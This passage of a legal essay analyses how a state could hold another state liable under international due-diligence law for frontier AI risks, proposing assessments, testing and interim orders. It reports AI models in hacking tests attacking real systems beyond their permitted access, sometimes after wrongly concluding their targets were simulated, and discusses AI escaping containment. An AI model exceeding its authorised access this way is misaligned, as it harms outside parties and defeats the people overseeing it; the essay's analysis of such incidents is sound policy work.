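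One explanation is that the model mistook the outside world for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated replications, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

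These tests show that advanced models sometimes exceed the limits people set for them, and that this can affect strangers, but not that a model could kill large numbers of people or defeat a serious effort to shut it down. AISI noticed and investigated the activity, so people recovered from this failure of containment.

Anthropic has also disclosed four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

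State B's lawyers could cite 9 incidents in 43 runs, and State A's could cite 4 in 481 million transcripts, but neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe. State B's figure comes from a hacking exercise with the safeguards off. Most of the transcripts behind State A's figure showed no sign of internet access, so those models had little chance to attack anyone outside. The missed incident may matter more to a court than either figure, since it suggests that a government should not rely on a company's first account of its own failures.

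State B could also quote the developers. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026). He explained that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026).

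Amodei was admitting that the existing precautions were not good enough for the next model, despite having a commercial reason not to. But he did not say that a catastrophe was likely. He wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though never precisely zero. He also has an interest in presenting his company as the responsible one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise he could not justify taking part in the race. Mowshowitz himself thinks that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate".

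This evidence should be enough to require State A to assess the risk, but not to prove that its precautions are too weak to prevent a catastrophe. State B would also need to explain how a fake account on a software site could lead to mass casualties, and experts still disagree about several of the steps in between.

### What a careful government would require

Other governments' requirements are a useful starting point. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva policy centre, describes growing agreement on testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and on reporting serious incidents. California requires companies to report the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and events involving loss of control. New York sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. In June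 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, and he rejected mandatory licensing.

State A's voluntary testing resembles the American scheme. State A would argue that governments have discretion over their methods and that a voluntary scheme works if every company joins. State B would reply that the most careless company is the most likely to stay out. State B has the better argument, because due diligence requires a government to supervise private companies, and it cannot do this if they are free to refuse.

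Testing before release also comes too late for some of the accidents that State B fears. A company uses its models internally first, often to help build the next ones, and a system could escape control during that period. Anthropic has responded with an experimental rule that, according to Lotz, requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on improving later ones. State A could impose a similar rule on every company.

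Amodei's essay also proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. State A could hardly call these measures unworkable when the head of a leading developer has asked for them. But a company's proposals do not set the legal standard. Neither does the safety report, which makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

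National AI laws also do not prove that governments think they owe these measures to other countries. A judge who followed Petrén would ask for evidence of that belief, and no government seems to have declared in 2026 that it owes other states due diligence over frontier AI. The laws are still good evidence of which precautions are practical.

Sayapin would go further and turn due diligence into a continuous duty of "anticipatory risk management", with mandatory risk assessments for high-impact AI. He understates the existing law when he presents this as a reform, because states already have to assess serious risks in advance and monitor them afterwards. His call for collective limits on some technologies, even where a state has not consented to them, would be new.

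State A will also ask what State B does at home. State B has no frontier company, but its hospitals and banks may use State A's models, and it may not regulate that use. If so, both the use and the lack of regulation would count against State B under Article 10 of the Articles on Prevention. State B would be wise to pass its own AI safety law before it complains about another state's.

### When the danger comes from several countries

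State A will argue that stopping its company would not make State B safe, because companies elsewhere are building similar systems. Suppose five companies, two of them in State A, each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 0.5% a year. If State A halves the risk from its two companies, the total falls to about 0.4%. That reduction is small, but it is all that State A's precautions could achieve, and other governments' failure to take precautions does not excuse State A from taking its own.

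The race between companies gives State A a better argument. If its precautions slow its companies down, a reckless company in State C may take the lead and neglect safety to stay there. If the risk from that company rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the total risk becomes 0.6%, and State B is worse off than before.

This argument cannot justify refusing every precaution. Better security for model weights need not slow a company much, and it makes theft by a reckless rival harder. The argument also fails when the rivals are in the same country, because one law can slow them all. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, much of the pressure on an American company comes from competitors that the American government could regulate.

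A court could examine State A's failures without deciding whether State C had broken the law. This would be harder if State A defended itself by pointing to the race, because the court would need to know what State C's companies were doing. Tomka had the same worry about judging Britain when the other nuclear powers were not part of the case.

### The letter to State A

State B should first send State A a letter accusing it of specific breaches, something the Marshall Islands never did with Britain. The letter should allege that State A has never assessed the danger to other countries and does not supervise the training. It should rely separately on the duty to assess, the general duty of care and, if a treaty applies, the right to life.

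State B can collect better evidence than the laboratory's neighbour could, because anyone can use a model once the company has released it, while nobody can buy a sample of the virus. British and American government testers have assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading American ones. State B could submit results from its own tests, or ask a friendly government to run them. Tests of released models will not reveal much about an unreleased one.

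The six-month wait in the Articles on Prevention is a problem because a company may finish training one model and start on the next in that time. State B should therefore ask at once for a pause, or at least for advance notice of the next large training run. Under the ordinary procedure, a state notifies a few neighbours, but State A would have to notify almost every country. It could do this by publishing its assessment with the dangerous details removed.

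### What State B could ask for

State B's most realistic request is for an assessment, followed by independent testing whose results it can see. It could also ask State A to make testing compulsory and to set minimum security standards for model weights. State B should direct these requests at State A's system of supervision, because if it complains only about a particular model, the company may replace that model before judgment. State A will then argue that the claim has lost its object, as the claims in *Nuclear Tests* did.

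A ban on training would be much harder to obtain. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) argues that governments should prohibit some AI risks rather than manage them, and names "uncontainable" AI as an obvious candidate. He proposes an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to help enforce such limits. Without a treaty, State B would have to argue that State A can take proper care only by stopping the training. Chesterman's account of the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene-splicing gives that argument some support, because the biologists there deferred experiments they could not guarantee to contain. However, they did so by their own agreement rather than under a court order.

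An interim order would have the best chance of being granted if it concerned one irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. State B could ask a court to forbid publication until State A had assessed the danger, and the company could continue its other work in the meantime. The order would protect against misuse and unsupervised copies of the model, but not against a system that escaped from the company's own computers.

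Tran thinks lawyers have concentrated on preventing harm from AI and neglected compensation, and considers options such as strict liability and shared compensation funds. State B could ask State A to make its companies carry insurance, with the government covering losses above a limit, as some countries do for nuclear plants. That would help after a moderate accident but be of little use after the worst ones, which Tran accepts would exceed what any single state could handle.

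If State A were the United States or China, an advisory opinion might be State B's only route to the ICJ. The question put to the court should expressly include whether the duty of prevention covers harm caused by software, because otherwise the judges could describe the duty in general terms and leave that point undecided.
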